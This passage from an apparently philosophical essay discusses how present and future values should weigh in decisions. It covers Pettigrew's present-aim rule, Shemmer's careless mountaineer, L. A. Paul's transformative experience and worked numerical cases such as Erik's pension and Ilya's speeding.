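Second, nothing shows that a person's wants about what to want should override their other wants. Pettigrew describes enjoying reality television while wishing that he preferred Handel. He could resolve the conflict by changing his tastes or by giving up his snobbery about them.

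The first objection is less serious for someone who already accepts the present-aim rule, because she can use her present wants at every level. The second doesn't apply if she simply ranks whole lives, including the wants she would have in them, without letting any level overrule another. Suppose a man considering adoption makes this ranking:

| Life | His present score |
|---|---|
| He stays childless with his present values | 6 |
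| He adopts and comes to value parenthood | 7 |
| He adopts and his values stay the same | 1 |

If q is the probability that adopting would change his values, adopting scores 7q + (1 − q), which is more than 6 when q is above 5/6. His later values can therefore make adopting the right choice, but only because he would now like to have them. Similarly, the philosopher's present score of 1 for Wyoming may already account for how content he would be there. If he doesn't care about that kind of contentment, a ranking based on his present aims gives it no weight.

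### Erik's pension and the careless mountaineer

Present aims have to cover more than present tastes, as Erik's pension scheme shows. It offers him the theme-park trip at ninety for £50 now. Suppose he would score the rides at 10 today but at −5 at ninety, and that £50 is worth 1 to him. If he went by his present tastes, he would buy the trip even though he would dislike it at ninety. Pettigrew's brother jokingly made this mistake when he refused to learn to like broccoli because he would then end up eating it, and he hated it.

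Erik presumably now wants a trip he will enjoy when he takes it. By that aim, the trip scores −6 including its cost, and he should keep his money. So the present-aim rule gives the right answer as long as he now cares about what he will enjoy at ninety.

Now suppose the scheme offers a steam-train trip that he would score at 8 when he is ninety, although trains bore him today. If k is how much he cares about his enjoyment at ninety compared with his enjoyment now, he should pay when 8k is more than 1. If he doesn't care at all about his enjoyment at ninety, the instrumental version gives him no reason to pay.

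Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, discusses a more dangerous form of this indifference. A young mountaineer jumps between rocks without a rope. He knows he could fall and spend the rest of his life disabled and in pain, but he doesn't care. Parfit thinks future agony always gives a person a reason to prevent it now. The philosopher Sharon Street thinks it does so only if the person now cares about the agony or about something it would affect.

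David Sobel agrees with Parfit about agony but, like Street, thinks that reasons come from desires. He proposes that someone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to help himself get it. Shemmer objects that this assumes future concerns count now, which is what it is supposed to show. A birthday ten years away will be *my* birthday, but that is no reason to celebrate it today. The principle also doesn't settle how much weight future reasons should get. And if an intellectual expected to lose all his interests except money, it would require him to start working towards a fortune he can't see the point of.

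The intellectual's case seems quite different from the mountaineer's. The mountaineer doesn't object to being free from pain later in life, whereas the intellectual isn't attracted to the life his later self will want. A critical present-aim theorist could therefore require people to care about their future agony without requiring them to promote every project they will later adopt.

### Not knowing what one will value

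So far the agents have mostly known how their aims would change. In *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul argues that people often can't know this. Nobody can tell what a durian tastes like before trying one, and she thinks becoming a parent is similar, except that it may also change what someone most values. Before having a child, a woman can't accurately imagine what being a parent would be like for her, so she can't say how much she would value it.

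Not knowing what an experience will be like is a different problem from deciding which aims count. Someone trying a durian for the first time faces the first problem even if her aims stay the same, whereas the woman considering marriage knows how her aims would change but not which of them to use in deciding.

In his blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II*, Pettigrew handles this ignorance by assigning probabilities to the utilities an agent may come to have. Suppose a woman thinks that if she has a child, she is equally likely to score parenthood at 10 or at 2, so her expected later score is 6. If she always scores childless life at 5, her later aims favour having the child. But if she now scores parenthood at 3, her present aims favour remaining childless, and learning more about her later score wouldn't settle which aims to follow.

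Paul replies to such proposals that a person who relies on other parents' reports isn't choosing authentically, because she hasn't imagined the life from the inside. Paul suggests that she should ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become. The present-aim rule can count that wish, since she has it now. But the rule doesn't fully avoid Paul's problem, because a woman who now wants a life she will find fulfilling still needs to know which life that is.

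### When future reasons count now

Some views let later aims count in certain cases but not in others. Pettigrew's blog post proposes one that divides a person's values into three kinds:

- Only her present judgement counts about what is objectively valuable.
- Her wants about her life as a whole count at every moment from now on.
- Her enjoyment of an experience counts only while she is having it.

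She scores an outcome by adding these values together. The nobleman should then sign his document, because he thinks giving the land away is objectively valuable and only his present judgement of its value counts. Erik should refuse the theme park, because the only enjoyment that counts is what he would feel at ninety.

In an intermediate case, a woman can arrange now to take her dream job abroad in twenty years, but this would end a friendship that she will by then value more than the job. Suppose she will live another fifty years and, whichever she chooses, will prefer the life with the job by 2 points a year for the first twenty years and the life with the friendship by 3 points a year for the last thirty. The totals favour the friendship by 90 to 40. She should choose the job only if her preference will take more than thirty years to change.

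This matches most people's judgements about these cases better than counting only present aims or giving every later aim equal weight. But the results depend on how we classify each want. Aneri's later change of mind counts if her liking for self-direction is a want about her own life, but not if it is a view about what is objectively valuable. A young bigot would also be entitled to bind his more tolerant later self, as long as he thought his prejudices were objectively correct. And the formula adds scores instead of averaging them, so Bricker's case of the man with cancer counts against it.

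Shemmer defends another intermediate view. He thinks that only present concerns are basic sources of reasons, but that people often misjudge them. Under temptation or social pressure, they convince themselves that they care less about the future than they do. They may therefore be justified in treating future reasons as present ones, and in making that policy harder to abandon, as a constitution makes certain laws harder to change. A constitution may require two thirds of the votes for a change instead of half, so each vote for the change counts for three quarters of what it otherwise would.

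His example is Ilya, who is twenty and about to drive across the country with friends. He expects them to urge him to speed, and he knows their teasing will distort his judgement of what he cares about. Suppose that in the car his wish to speed feels worth 6 and his concern about a crash 5. If he counts the wish at three quarters of its apparent strength, it falls to 4.5 and he slows down. A wish that felt worth 8 would still count for 6, so he would speed. The policy applies even if he has hours to reconsider it, because more time to think won't help while his friends are teasing him.

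This gives Ilya a reason to listen to his future self without requiring everyone to do so. It can't help the mountaineer if he really doesn't care about his future, because then the policy has no hidden concern to protect. It also doesn't settle the nobleman's case, because he may be perfectly clear about what he wants when he asks for his land back.
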